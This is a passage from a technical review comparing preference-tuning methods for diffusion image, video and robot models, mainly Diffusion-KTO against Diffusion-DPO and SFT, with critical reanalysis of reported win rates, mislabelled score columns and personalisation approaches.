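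Diffusion LAIR, the method in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, works with a fixed dataset but needs a group of scored images for each prompt. It uses both the order of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them, and its loss has a bounded optimum. The paper reports strong results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, including on image editing.

### Other sources of labels

*CompAlign* (2025) uses an automatic evaluator to label each image a win or a loss on prompts that combine several elements. It then trains on these labels with the Diffusion-KTO objective. The labels don't require a percentile cutoff, but difficult prompts will still produce more losses. The paper also adds images from stronger generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL-E 3, so that a weaker model has successful examples to learn from.

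*GuardPaint* (2026), a paper on image safety, adapts the BCO loss to diffusion models and measures each model's error on the predicted clean image instead of the noise. Its stated reason is that noise errors vary too much between steps. But converting the squared noise error to a squared clean-image error multiplies it by $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, which is 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and about 10,000 at the noisiest step the paper considers. Without a compensating weight, very noisy steps could dominate training. TGO's formula for diffusion models has the same problem if implemented literally.

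*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trains only on examples of what users want, with an objective designed to limit overfitting. Leaving out disliked images avoids the risk of labelling a good attempt at a hard prompt as a failure, but the model gets no direct evidence of what users dislike.

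## Results against pairwise Diffusion-DPO

Li and colleagues report that Diffusion-KTO makes better images than Diffusion-DPO, according to both human judges and automatic scorers. This is unexpected because the training data, Pick-a-Pic v2, consists of comparisons, which Diffusion-DPO uses directly and Diffusion-KTO first breaks up into single labels. Later tests of the weights each team released mostly agree with Li and colleagues. The gap shrinks when researchers train models with both methods themselves, and Diffusion-DPO did better in one test where both methods started from a model that had already been through SFT.

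### The original comparison

Li and colleagues generated five images per prompt with each model, kept the one with the median score, and counted how often Diffusion-KTO's image scored higher than the other model's. They did this with five scorers on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set, the HPS v2 test set and PartiPrompts, a benchmark of 1,632 prompts. The table gives Diffusion-KTO's win rates (%) over Diffusion-DPO, with the paper's column headings.

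| Starting model | Prompts | Aesthetics | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | Pick-a-Pic | 74.2 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| | HPS v2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| | PartiPrompts | 66.2 | 52.7 | 56.4 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| Stable Diffusion v2-1 | Pick-a-Pic | 63.8 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| | HPS v2 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
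| | PartiPrompts | 66.0 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 49.2 | 44.7 |

Diffusion-KTO clearly beats Diffusion-DPO on the aesthetics classifier and ImageReward in all six rows. The two methods are close to even throughout on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1-5, Diffusion-KTO's lead is largest on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, which come from the same pool of users as the training data. On PartiPrompts, the two methods are nearly even on PickScore.

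Li and colleagues also compared Diffusion-KTO with other methods on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. By PickScore, it won 85.2 per cent of comparisons against the original Stable Diffusion v1-5, 72.8 per cent against SFT, 73.6 per cent against D3PO and 96.6 per cent against AlignProp, which trains by passing a scorer's gradient back through the sampling process. They also tested conditional SFT (CSFT), which trains on both liked and disliked images but adds "good image" or "bad image" to the prompt. Diffusion-KTO beat CSFT 73.6 per cent of the time by PickScore but only 50.6 per cent by aesthetics score, so CSFT's much simpler use of the same labels produced about equally attractive pictures by that measure.

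The human study used 100 prompts from the HPS v2 set, 25 in each of four styles, and 300 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw two images side by side in random order and chose the one they preferred for the prompt. They chose Diffusion-KTO's image over the original model's 75 per cent of the time, over SFT's 72 per cent and over Diffusion-DPO's 69 per cent.

It's unclear whether the 300 responses were split across the three comparisons or collected for each one. The 69 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points with 100 responses and about 5 with 300, so the preference over Diffusion-DPO is probably real in both cases. The three rates together look less plausible, because they imply that these judges saw little improvement over the original model from either Diffusion-DPO or SFT. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose Diffusion-DPO's image over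 the original model's only 57 per cent of the time, and SFT's image over the original model's only 54 per cent.

### Mislabelled columns

Li and colleagues also report mean scores on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, but the headings for ImageReward and HPS v2 are almost certainly swapped. The next table shows their figures alongside those Bai and colleagues measured in 2026.

| Model | Li: headed "ImageReward" | Li: headed "HPS v2" | Bai: ImageReward | Bai: HPS v2.1 |
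|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 0.333 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.247 |
| SFT | 0.336 | 0.485 | 0.502 | 0.272 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.339 | 0.293 | 0.343 | 0.259 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.342 | 0.623 | 0.638 | 0.281 |

The column headed "HPS v2" closely follows Bai and colleagues' ImageReward scores. The margins are also consistent with the HPS v2 and ImageReward headings being swapped. They are about 0.04 in the "HPS v2" column and 0.002 in the other, and ImageReward scores vary far more between images than HPS v2 scores do. In a separate breakdown by style, Li and colleagues report ImageReward scores of 0.47 to 0.80 and HPS scores of 0.33 to 0.37, so there the wider range is under ImageReward, as expected.

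The HPS v2 and ImageReward headings may be swapped in the win-rate tables too. In the text, Li and colleagues claim a significant lead over Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics, PickScore and HPS v2, and similar performance on the other scorers. This would fit if 78.4 were the HPS v2 win rate and 51.6 the ImageReward one.

The AlignProp results suggest otherwise. With the headings of the mean scores corrected, AlignProp has an ImageReward of 0.195, which is better than the original model's 0.102, so Diffusion-KTO should beat AlignProp less often than it beats the original model. The win rates headed "ImageReward" fit this pattern, at 84.4 per cent against AlignProp and 87.2 per cent against the original model, whereas those headed "HPS v2" are 90.2 and 62.0 per cent. The ImageReward win rates therefore probably have the right heading, and the paper's text may describe the mislabelled mean scores.

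A separate problem is that the HPS v2 win rates are too low. Diffusion-KTO beats the original model in only 62.0 per cent of comparisons on this measure, whereas Kang and colleagues found 85.8 per cent for the released Diffusion-KTO weights. In every row of the comparison with Diffusion-DPO, the HPS v2 win rate is within about five points of the CLIP win rate. HPS v2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so Li and colleagues' program may have loaded CLIP weights without the fine-tuning. This is a guess, but it would also explain why their HPS v2 means are above 0.33 when Bai and colleagues' are below 0.29. The HPS v2 results in the original paper are best ignored. The independent HPS v2 results favour Diffusion-KTO over Diffusion-DPO by a wide margin, so the error probably made Diffusion-KTO look worse than it was.

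### Sample size, tuning and the choice of rival

Every win rate on the Pick-a-Pic prompts is a multiple of 0.2 per cent, as expected from 500 comparisons. This fits the method, in which each model generates 2,500 images, five for each of 500 prompts, but only the median image for each prompt is compared. The printed 95 per cent margins, which reach ±1.96 points, match 2,500 independent comparisons instead. With 500, the margin for a win rate near 50 per cent is ±4.4 points.

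The main results on these prompts still hold with the larger margins. Diffusion-KTO's win rate over Diffusion-DPO is 61.8 ± 4.3 on PickScore and 78.4 ± 3.6 on ImageReward. The CLIP win rate of 53.2 looks significant with the printed margin, but with the larger one it is consistent with no difference. On PartiPrompts, 1,632 comparisons give a margin of ±2.4, so the PickScore win rate of 52.7 is only just distinguishable from even.

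Tuning may also have helped Diffusion-KTO. Li and colleagues chose the labelling rule, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the value function by comparing mean PickScores on the HPS v2 prompts, then used the same prompts as a test set. The PickScore win rate on those prompts (60.3) is therefore probably somewhat too high. PartiPrompts is the only test set that did not come from Pick-a-Pic users or influence the settings, and the PickScore lead on Stable Diffusion v1-5 nearly disappears there. The human study also drew its prompts from the HPS v2 set, although the tuning did not use its participants' judgments.

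For Stable Diffusion v1-5, Li and colleagues used the weights released by the Diffusion-DPO team as their baseline, so it differs from their own model in training length, batch size and learning rate as well as in loss. For v2-1, they trained the Diffusion-DPO baseline themselves with the official code.

That should make the v2-1 comparison fairer, but the retrained Diffusion-DPO model seems to have learned very little. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO beat the original v2-1 model 70.0 per cent of the time by PickScore and beat Diffusion-DPO 67.4 per cent. If Diffusion-DPO had clearly improved the model, it would have been much harder to beat than the original. On v1-5 the figures are 85.2 and 61.8 per cent. Li and colleagues don't describe any tuning of Diffusion-DPO for v2-1, so its larger loss there is weak evidence against pairwise training.

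### How much comes from the liked images alone

Bai and colleagues re-evaluated SFT, Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with prompts from the same three sources. Diffusion-KTO had a higher mean score than Diffusion-DPO on every scorer and every prompt set. SFT, which uses no disliked images, also scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward, HPS v2.1 and aesthetics for all three sets, and scored lower only on PickScore and CLIP.

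Diffusion-KTO draws 80 per cent of its training examples from the liked images, and for those its update is a weighted form of SFT. Some of its advantage over Diffusion-DPO should therefore come from imitating good pictures. We can estimate how much by dividing SFT's gain over the original model by Diffusion-KTO's. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, for instance, SFT raised ImageReward by 0.388, which is 74 per cent of Diffusion-KTO's gain of 0.525.

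| Prompts | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 56% | 74% | 74% | 31% | 111% |
| PartiPrompts | 46% | 70% | 51% | 30% | 105% |
| HPS v2 | 72% | 67% | 56% | −10% | 105% |

SFT accounts for all of the improvement in looks, at least half of the improvement in ImageReward and HPS v2.1, and little or none of the improvement in CLIP. So Diffusion-KTO improves on SFT mainly by matching images to prompts better. This makes sense if liked and disliked images for a prompt are often similarly attractive but differ in how well they show what the user asked for. These figures don't isolate the effect of the disliked images, though, because Diffusion-KTO also reweights the liked ones through its value function.

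### Problems in the re-evaluation

Two other rows in Bai and colleagues' table, for AlignProp and DSPO (another preference method), can't be right. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts and PartiPrompts, both methods have exactly the same scores as the original model on all five scorers. On the HPS v2 prompts, they differ slightly from the original but are identical to each other. The most likely cause is that the program never loaded the trained weights. Other papers found large effects for both methods. AlignProp lowered the mean PickScore from 20.39 to 19.12 in Li and colleagues' test, and DSPO beat the original model in 76.9 per cent of Kang and colleagues' comparisons on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over five scorers.

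The rows for SFT, Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO look sound, because they closely match Li and colleagues' means once the headings are corrected. *ToPO* (2026), which introduces another pairwise method, provides a further check by scoring the released weights on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Diffusion-KTO scored 0.618 on ImageReward and Diffusion-DPO scored 0.250. Their HPS v2 means were 0.281 and 0.259, the same as in Bai and colleagues' table to three decimal places.

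Bai and colleagues' own method, TGO, came first on all 15 combinations of scorer and prompt set, but its lead over Diffusion-KTO is too small to mean much. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, TGO scored 21.05 on PickScore and Diffusion-KTO scored 20.94, a lead of 0.11. In a separate test of the percentile threshold, TGO scored 21.13 at its default percentile, a difference of 0.08 from the first result even though the two should describe the same setting. On aesthetics, the two TGO results also differ by 0.08, and the lead over Diffusion-KTO is only 0.04.

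GPT-5, judging images generated from the Pick-a-Pic prompts, also preferred TGO's to every baseline's, but these include the baselines whose weights probably never loaded.

The two methods also seem to have used the same training labels, because Bai and colleagues report exactly the same numbers of liked and disliked images as Diffusion-KTO, although they describe splitting at the median. Any real difference between the methods would therefore come from the loss, the confidence weight or the training settings.

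### Retraining both methods

Kang and colleagues tested the released weights and trained each method themselves on Pick-a-Pic v2. The table gives win rates (%) over the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Model | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | Aesthetics | ImageReward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | 77.8 | 69.3 | 56.9 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
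| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 80.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Diffusion-KTO, released | 80.8 | 85.8 | 59.8 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| Diffusion-KTO, retrained | 75.2 | 83.4 | 58.5 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| SFT | 80.0 | 84.2 | 59.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 |

Diffusion-KTO leads Diffusion-DPO by an average of 9.4 points with the released weights. With the retrained models, the lead falls to 4.8 points, and Diffusion-DPO is ahead on PickScore and CLIP. The same split between the scorers appears on PartiPrompts and on a third set of prompts from HPS v2, so which method is better depends on the scorer. The pairwise loss does better on PickScore even though both models and PickScore were trained on feedback from the same users.

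SFT does at least as well as Diffusion-KTO in this test. Its average matches that of the released Diffusion-KTO weights and is 2.6 points above that of the retrained model. This conflicts with the original paper, where Diffusion-KTO beat SFT in 72.8 per cent of comparisons by PickScore and 72 per cent of human judgments. The SFT models in the two tests probably differ. The SFT loss does not limit how far the model moves from its starting weights, so the results depend heavily on the learning rate and the length of training. A poorly tuned SFT baseline makes any method compared with it look better.

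Changes to the training procedure also mattered more than the choice between the two losses. Kang and colleagues let the reference model follow the trained model up to a fixed distance and gave more weight to the noisy early steps of generation. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, these changes raised Diffusion-DPO's average from 69.4 to 78.8 per cent but Diffusion-KTO's only from 74.2 to 75.3, so the improved pairwise method did better than either version of Diffusion-KTO.

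### Starting both from SFT

If imitation explains much of Diffusion-KTO's lead, giving Diffusion-DPO a round of SFT first should close the gap. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* includes such a test. The paper fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1-5 on the 500 Pick-a-Pic images with the highest HPS v2 scores, continues training with either Diffusion-DPO or Diffusion-KTO, and compares each result with its own model, Diffusion-DRO. The table shows Diffusion-DRO's win rate (%) on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, so a lower number means the other model did better.

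| Rival | PickScore | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | 78.4 | 83.2 | 41.4 | 84.2 |
| Diffusion-KTO, released | 74.2 | 69.0 | 42.2 | 66.6 |
| SFT only | 71.2 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-KTO | 70.2 | 58.6 | 64.0 | 58.6 |

The released Diffusion-KTO weights are stronger than the released Diffusion-DPO weights on every scorer except CLIP, where the two are about equal. When both methods start from an SFT model, Diffusion-DPO is stronger on all four scorers, and Diffusion-KTO adds almost nothing to SFT. Most of these differences are within the margin of error for 500 comparisons, but results on the much larger HPS v2 set are similar. On that set, Diffusion-DRO's win rate by PickScore was 63.6 per cent against the SFT-started Diffusion-DPO, 71.1 per cent against the SFT-started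 Diffusion-KTO and 70.6 per cent against SFT alone.

These results fit the idea that the pairwise loss provides useful contrast but little imitation, and so combines well with SFT. Another possible explanation is that Diffusion-KTO spent most of the second stage on liked images much more ordinary than the 500 images, which were the best in the dataset by one scorer, and this undid some of what the model had learned from them. If so, a lower $\gamma$ might have suited Diffusion-KTO better, since 0.8 was chosen for a model without prior SFT.

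The same paper reports a user study with prompts from the HPS v2 set. People preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original model 75 per cent of the time, to the SFT-started Diffusion-KTO 66.7 per cent and to the SFT-started Diffusion-DPO 56.7 per cent. This indirectly favours Diffusion-DPO over Diffusion-KTO, the reverse of the result in Li and colleagues' human study. But the percentages are consistent with as few as 60 answers per comparison, and with so few, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. Neither study asked people to compare Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO after the same SFT.

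### Larger image models

Two 2026 papers compare preference methods on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger and better image generator than v1-5, but neither includes Diffusion-KTO in that comparison. *ToPO* includes Diffusion-KTO in its v1-5 table but replaces it with MaPO, another pairwise method, for SDXL, probably because the table uses released weights and Li and colleagues released theirs for v1-5. In the Linear-DPO paper, Li, Xu and colleagues compare the original SDXL with SFT, Diffusion-DPO and MaPO. They also omit Diffusion-KTO from their tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

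The SDXL results are still relevant to Diffusion-KTO because SFT does much worse than Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. On *ToPO*'s Pick-a-Pic prompts, SDXL scored 0.647 on ImageReward after SFT on the winning images and 0.934 after Diffusion-DPO. SFT also scored lower on the other four scorers. On v1-5, by contrast, Bai and colleagues found that SFT scored higher on ImageReward, with 0.502 compared to 0.343 for Diffusion-DPO.

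The training images probably explain this. Most of Pick-a-Pic's pictures are better than v1-5's usual output, so imitating the liked ones helps v1-5, but SDXL gains much less from imitating pictures that are no better than its own. A pairwise loss can still teach SDXL which of two pictures people prefer. Diffusion-KTO takes four-fifths of its training draws from liked images, so it might lose much of its advantage on SDXL or even make the model worse.

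Li and colleagues' results on v2-1 fit this explanation, since that model generated some of the Pick-a-Pic images. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO's PickScore win rate over the starting model was 85.2 per cent for v1-5 and 70.0 per cent for v2-1. However, Li and colleagues trained v2-1 with the settings they had tuned on v1-5, which could also have reduced the gain. A proper test on SDXL would need new liked and disliked images of suitable quality, or at least a search over $\gamma$.

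### Styles and unsafe images

Li and colleagues report Diffusion-KTO's mean scores for each of the four styles in the HPS v2 set. ImageReward was about 0.80 for both concept art and paintings, 0.72 for animation and 0.47 for photographs. They attribute this to Pick-a-Pic, whose users ask for a lot of artistic images. But PickScore was highest for photographs. Scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale, and the breakdown omits the original model, so it doesn't show which styles improved most.

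On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Li and colleagues' safety checker flagged 4.4 per cent of the original model's images, 5.4 per cent of Diffusion-KTO's and 5.8 per cent of Diffusion-DPO's. On the HPS v2 prompts, which had been filtered more strictly, it flagged 1.0 per cent of the original model's images and 1.3 per cent of those from each of the other two.

If the first test used one image for each of 500 prompts, the checker flagged 22, 27 and 29 images, and differences that small could be due to chance. Both methods trained on the same dataset and had similar rates, so any real increase is more likely to come from the data than from the loss.

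### Video and robots

Bai and colleagues also applied the KTO loss to a video generator, Wan 1.3B. They selected 15,218 prompts from VidProM, kept 80 per cent for training and drew a random subset of those. They trained a small set of added weights with SFT, KTO or TGO, using the reward model VideoReward. The table gives VideoReward scores, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to text | Overall |
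|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.796 | −0.432 | −0.864 | −2.092 |
| SFT | −0.605 | −0.416 | −0.671 | −1.692 |
| KTO | −0.583 | −0.103 | −0.685 | −1.370 |
| TGO | −0.563 | 0.063 | −0.675 | −1.176 |

SFT achieved 55 per cent of KTO's overall gain, similar to its share on images. Nearly all of KTO's advantage over SFT came from motion, which SFT hardly improved. Examples of bad movement may be especially useful to a video model, or VideoReward's motion score may be easier to raise. The same reward model supplied the training signal and the final scores, and no people judged the videos. The test had no Diffusion-DPO baseline, so it doesn't show whether single labels work as well as pairs for video.

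The losses also work on diffusion models that control robots. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, taught robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. Like an image generator, their model starts from random noise, but it denoises a sequence of arm movements and takes camera images instead of a prompt. Each garment had three folding styles, for nine tasks in total. Each task had 60 training demonstrations of the wanted style and 60 of an unwanted one. The score was the share of correct picks and places, from 0 to 1, over ten attempts.

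KTO scored higher than DPO on seven of the nine tasks. Its average score across all nine was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for DPO and 0.56 for ordinary denoising training on the wanted demonstrations. Moletta and colleagues' variant of KTO, which gives more weight to wanted and unwanted demonstrations that look alike, had the highest average, at 0.69.

The results varied greatly from one attempt to the next, and the difference between KTO and DPO was at least twice its standard error on only two tasks, both with sleeves. The average difference of 0.11 is about 2.4 standard errors. But the ten attempts at each task all used the same trained model, so they don't reflect how much the scores would change if the training were repeated. (The printed KTO formula also has a reversed sign, which would train the robot away from the wanted style. The program presumably used the correct one.)

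In this comparison, DPO also lacks the main theoretical advantage over KTO that it has for images. Two pictures in a Pick-a-Pic comparison share a prompt, so the constant $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, but a wanted and an unwanted demonstration come from separate recordings with different camera images, so each has its own constant and the two do not cancel.

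## Fitting a model to one user's likes and dislikes

A model trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 learns what thousands of people liked on average. Li and colleagues suggest that ratings of single images could also be used to fit a model to one person, because people who would find it tedious to rank pairs of images will still click "like" or "dislike". They support this with two experiments on simulated users.

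### Red images and high aesthetics scores

Both experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-5 with the settings of the main run. The first simulated user likes red. Li and colleagues made the liked images by raising the red channel of images from the Pick-a-Pic v2 training set, and used the unaltered originals as the disliked images. They measured redness as the average intensity of the red channel minus the average over all three channels. For example, if an image's red, green and blue channels average 150, 100 and 110, its redness is 30, and raising the red average to 180 increases its redness to 50.

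The second simulated user likes every image with a LAION aesthetics score of at least 7 and dislikes the rest of the training set.

Li and colleagues plotted redness and aesthetics scores during training and showed sample images. The first model's pictures turned redder with little change in content. The second model's pictures gained finer detail, such as clearer facial features, and more colours and textures. Li and colleagues conclude that Diffusion-KTO can learn arbitrary preferences from likes and dislikes of individual images.

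They give no win rates, human judgments or measure of how well the new images match their prompts, and they don't compare the results with SFT. Every liked image in the first experiment has extra red, so ordinary denoising training on those images should also make a model produce red pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the disliked images.

### Rules and people

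Both simulated users follow a fixed rule and never make a mistake. A real person may like an image one day and dislike a similar one the next. They may also reject a beautiful image because it shows the wrong animal, which the aesthetics classifier can't do because it ignores the prompt.

*Personalize at Test Time* gives some idea of how much inconsistent choices reduce prediction accuracy. Its method, PAT, predicts which of two images a user will choose. For five simulated users, each defined by fixed weights on five automatic scorers, it correctly predicted about 90 per cent of new choices after training on 100 pairs. For real Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 training pairs, it correctly predicted 77.1 per cent. Inconsistent choices explain only part of this gap, because the two tests also used different image features and amounts of data.

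The red experiment also has an advantage over a real user's history, because each liked image has a disliked twin with the same content, so the two classes differ only in colour. Training samples the twins separately and the loss doesn't pair them, but over many updates the effects of their shared content largely cancel, leaving the red tint. A real user might like a watercolour of a harbour and dislike a photograph of a dog, and the two labels wouldn't show whether the medium, the subject or the lighting made the difference.

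The aesthetics experiment has no such twins, but its simulated user has fairly ordinary taste. Diffusion-KTO trained on everyone's choices already raises the mean aesthetics score from 5.28 to 5.53, so a further increase is weak evidence that the loss can learn a taste most people don't share.

A score of 7 is also rare. The error margins that Li and colleagues report imply that scores for Stable Diffusion v1-5's images have a standard deviation of about 0.56. That puts 7 about three standard deviations above the mean, which implies that about one image in a thousand would reach it. The share in Pick-a-Pic was probably higher, because it contains images from better generators. If it was 1 per cent, about 9,300 of the 928,000 training images would have counted as liked. A person judging one image per second would need 258 hours to go through the whole set and find them.

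### Training on 200 labels

The published run makes about 80,000 draws over 10,000 iterations. With 200 labelled images, a run of that length would use each image 400 times on average, whereas the main experiment used most images only once.

Liked images account for 80 per cent of the draws. If the user likes 100 of the 200 images, each liked image is drawn 640 times and each disliked image 160 times. The noise differs on every draw, but the underlying image stays the same. If three of the liked images show a grey cat, the model could learn to generate grey cats instead of whatever the user liked about those images.

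The flat end of the logistic curve limits this to some extent, but less so if the program estimates the reference point from the same 200 images. Suppose training has brought the scaled rewards to 4 for liked images and −4 for disliked ones. In a batch with 80 per cent liked images, the average reward, used as the reference point, is 2.4. The margin for a liked image is then 1.6, compared with 4 for a reference point of zero. The slope of the curve is 0.140 instead of 0.018, so the model keeps fitting images it already fits well.

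Stopping earlier would reduce the repetition but also require new settings. Twenty-five passes through 200 images take only 625 iterations, while the learning rate warmup in the published run lasts 1,000.

Choosing the new settings for each person would be hard. If 40 of the 200 verdicts were set aside as a test, an accuracy of 70 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 points. The model's implicit reward may not predict those verdicts anyway, since Kang and colleagues found that this kind of reward ranked pairs of images little better than chance. The surest test would be to show the user new images from the tuned model, which means asking them for more feedback.

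### Feeding the verdicts in at sampling time

One way around the shortage of labels is to leave the diffusion model unchanged. In *FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023), liked and disliked images influence generation directly through the model's self-attention layers, which normally combine information from different parts of the picture.

At each denoising step, FABRIC adds noise to every feedback image to match the noise level of the new picture. It runs these images through the network and stores the inputs to the self-attention layers. When the network processes the new picture, these layers can also use the stored inputs. FABRIC uses those from liked images in the run with the prompt and those from disliked images in the run without it, so guidance moves the new picture towards the liked images and away from the disliked ones. The extra passes roughly double the generation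 time.

The tests used three rounds of four images. After each round, a program marked one image as liked and one as disliked, so the third round drew on two likes and two dislikes. The first test used 1,000 prompts, and the program marked the images with the highest and lowest scores from the first version of HPS. From the second round on, FABRIC's images had higher PickScores than those of the same models without feedback. The second test simulated a user with a particular picture in mind. Von Rütte and colleagues took the target pictures from those people had shared on an AI art website, and the program marked as liked the new image most similar to the target according to CLIP. Feedback again improved the results, and likes and dislikes together worked better than likes alone.

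Feedback helped most when FABRIC applied it only in the first half of denoising. But variety fell sharply after the first feedback, because new images soon closely resembled the liked ones. Randomly dropping 30 per cent of the words in the prompt restored some variety but made the images worse. FABRIC also has difficulty producing images that the original model would not have made from the prompt. It needs only a handful of labels, but its tests involved no people, so they have the same weakness as Li and colleagues' simulated users.

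### Training a classifier on a few minutes of labels

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, used real verdicts on single images. They trained a small classifier to estimate $r(x)$, the probability that image $x$ is acceptable, and used it to steer a frozen diffusion model towards the distribution

$$p_{\text{censored}}(x)\propto p(x)\,r(x)$$

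where $p(x)$ is the model's original distribution. This has the same form as the best model under the KL objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, with a reward of $\beta\log r(x)$. The method therefore aims at a similar target to preference fine-tuning but gets there by changing the sampler. In the version for Stable Diffusion, the program estimates the finished image at each step, computes how a small change would affect the classifier's output, and adjusts the predicted noise accordingly.

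The table shows how often each model produced the unwanted feature before and after.

| Model and unwanted feature | Unwanted examples used | Labelling time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: a 7 with a crossbar | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Churches: watermarks | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Tench, a fish: human faces | 30 | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
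| Bedrooms: visibly broken images | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4: unwanted text | 100 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

The Stable Diffusion test used about 600 labels in total. Steering worked better than discarding images the classifier rejected. On the tench model, with a classifier trained on the first round of labels, discarding left faces in about 30 per cent of the accepted images, while steering left them in 17.8 per cent.

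Collecting labels in several rounds also helped. When Yoon and colleagues trained on 30 tench images with faces and 30 without, all from the original model, faces remained in 6.8 per cent of the output. When they collected the same number over three rounds, labelling the improved sampler's output in each new round, this fell to 2.2 per cent. The user of a personal image generator could likewise label its latest images in each round.

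These results show that a few hundred labels can be enough to remove a clearly defined fault. They are weaker evidence about learning a user's taste, because the researchers supplied the labels themselves, mostly using unambiguous criteria, and the Stable Diffusion test covered a single prompt, "A photo of a human". The method also does not improve images that are already acceptable. A classifier for one person's taste would have to work across many prompts and detect much subtler differences.

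### Sharing a model across users

Full fine-tuning requires a separate copy of the diffusion model for each user. A low-rank adapter is much smaller. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers instead of 1.6 million. Switching the adapter off also restores the reference model that Diffusion-KTO needs, so the program doesn't have to hold a second copy in memory.

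The adapter saves storage but adds no information to the 200 labels. Additional information has to come from other people's feedback. One option is to train a shared model on everyone's feedback first and use it as the reference model for each personal adapter. The adapter then only has to learn how that person differs from the average user, because the shared model has already learned what most people consider a good picture.

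A second option is to train one network for all users and give it a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one person's taste. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*. They argue that a separate model for each person is impractical and may prevent the system from applying what it learned from one user to another.

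They give a vision-language model four pairs of images from a user's history, each with its prompt and the user's choice, and take an embedding from one of the model's internal layers. A simple test suggests that these embeddings capture something specific to the user. Given an embedding from one of 300 users, a classifier included the right user among its top 16 guesses 90 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

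The embedding $u$ enters the image generator, Stable Cascade, through added cross-attention layers. Dang and colleagues train only these layers, using the Diffusion-DPO loss on Pick-a-Pic v2. The reference model does not receive $u$.

The first test of the method used three simulated users, each of whom preferred the image that scored higher on a different measure (CLIP, aesthetics or HPS v2). A single network served all three, but it improved scores less than separate models trained for each user. The mean aesthetics score, for example, rose from 5.33 to 5.92 with the shared network and to 6.42 with the separate model. The shared network achieved 54 per cent of the separate model's gain on aesthetics, 70 per cent on CLIP and 77 per cent on HPS v2.

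For real Pick-a-Pic users, GPT-4o judged which of two new images each person would prefer, based on four of that person's earlier choices. It chose the personalised model's image over the original Stable Cascade's 83 per cent of the time for users in the training data and 78 per cent for new users, or 81 per cent overall. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 76 per cent.)

GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for the users, since its predictions matched their real choices 83 per cent of the time once inconsistent answers were left out. The comparison with the original Stable Cascade is a bigger problem, because only the personalised model was trained on hundreds of thousands of preferences. It could have won by making images that almost everyone prefers. Comparing it with the same model given another user's embedding would have separated personal taste from general quality.

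PAT, the method in *Personalize at Test Time*, leaves the generator frozen and describes each user with 50 weights. A shared evaluator scores an image on 50 visual dimensions, and the user's reward is the weighted sum:

$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u^\top s(c,x),\qquad \lambda_u=G+b_u$$

Here $s$ is the list of scores, $G$ contains the weights common to all users and $b_u$ is one user's deviation from them. A penalty on large deviations keeps the estimate close to $G$ for users with little data. To generate an image, the program adjusts the initial noise to raise the user's reward.

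For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, a single set of weights shared by everyone predicted 69.3 per cent of new choices, and personal weights did about 8 percentage points better. A few dozen choices therefore contain usable information about individual taste. The personalised images won 63.0 per cent of comparisons with images from the unpersonalised generator.

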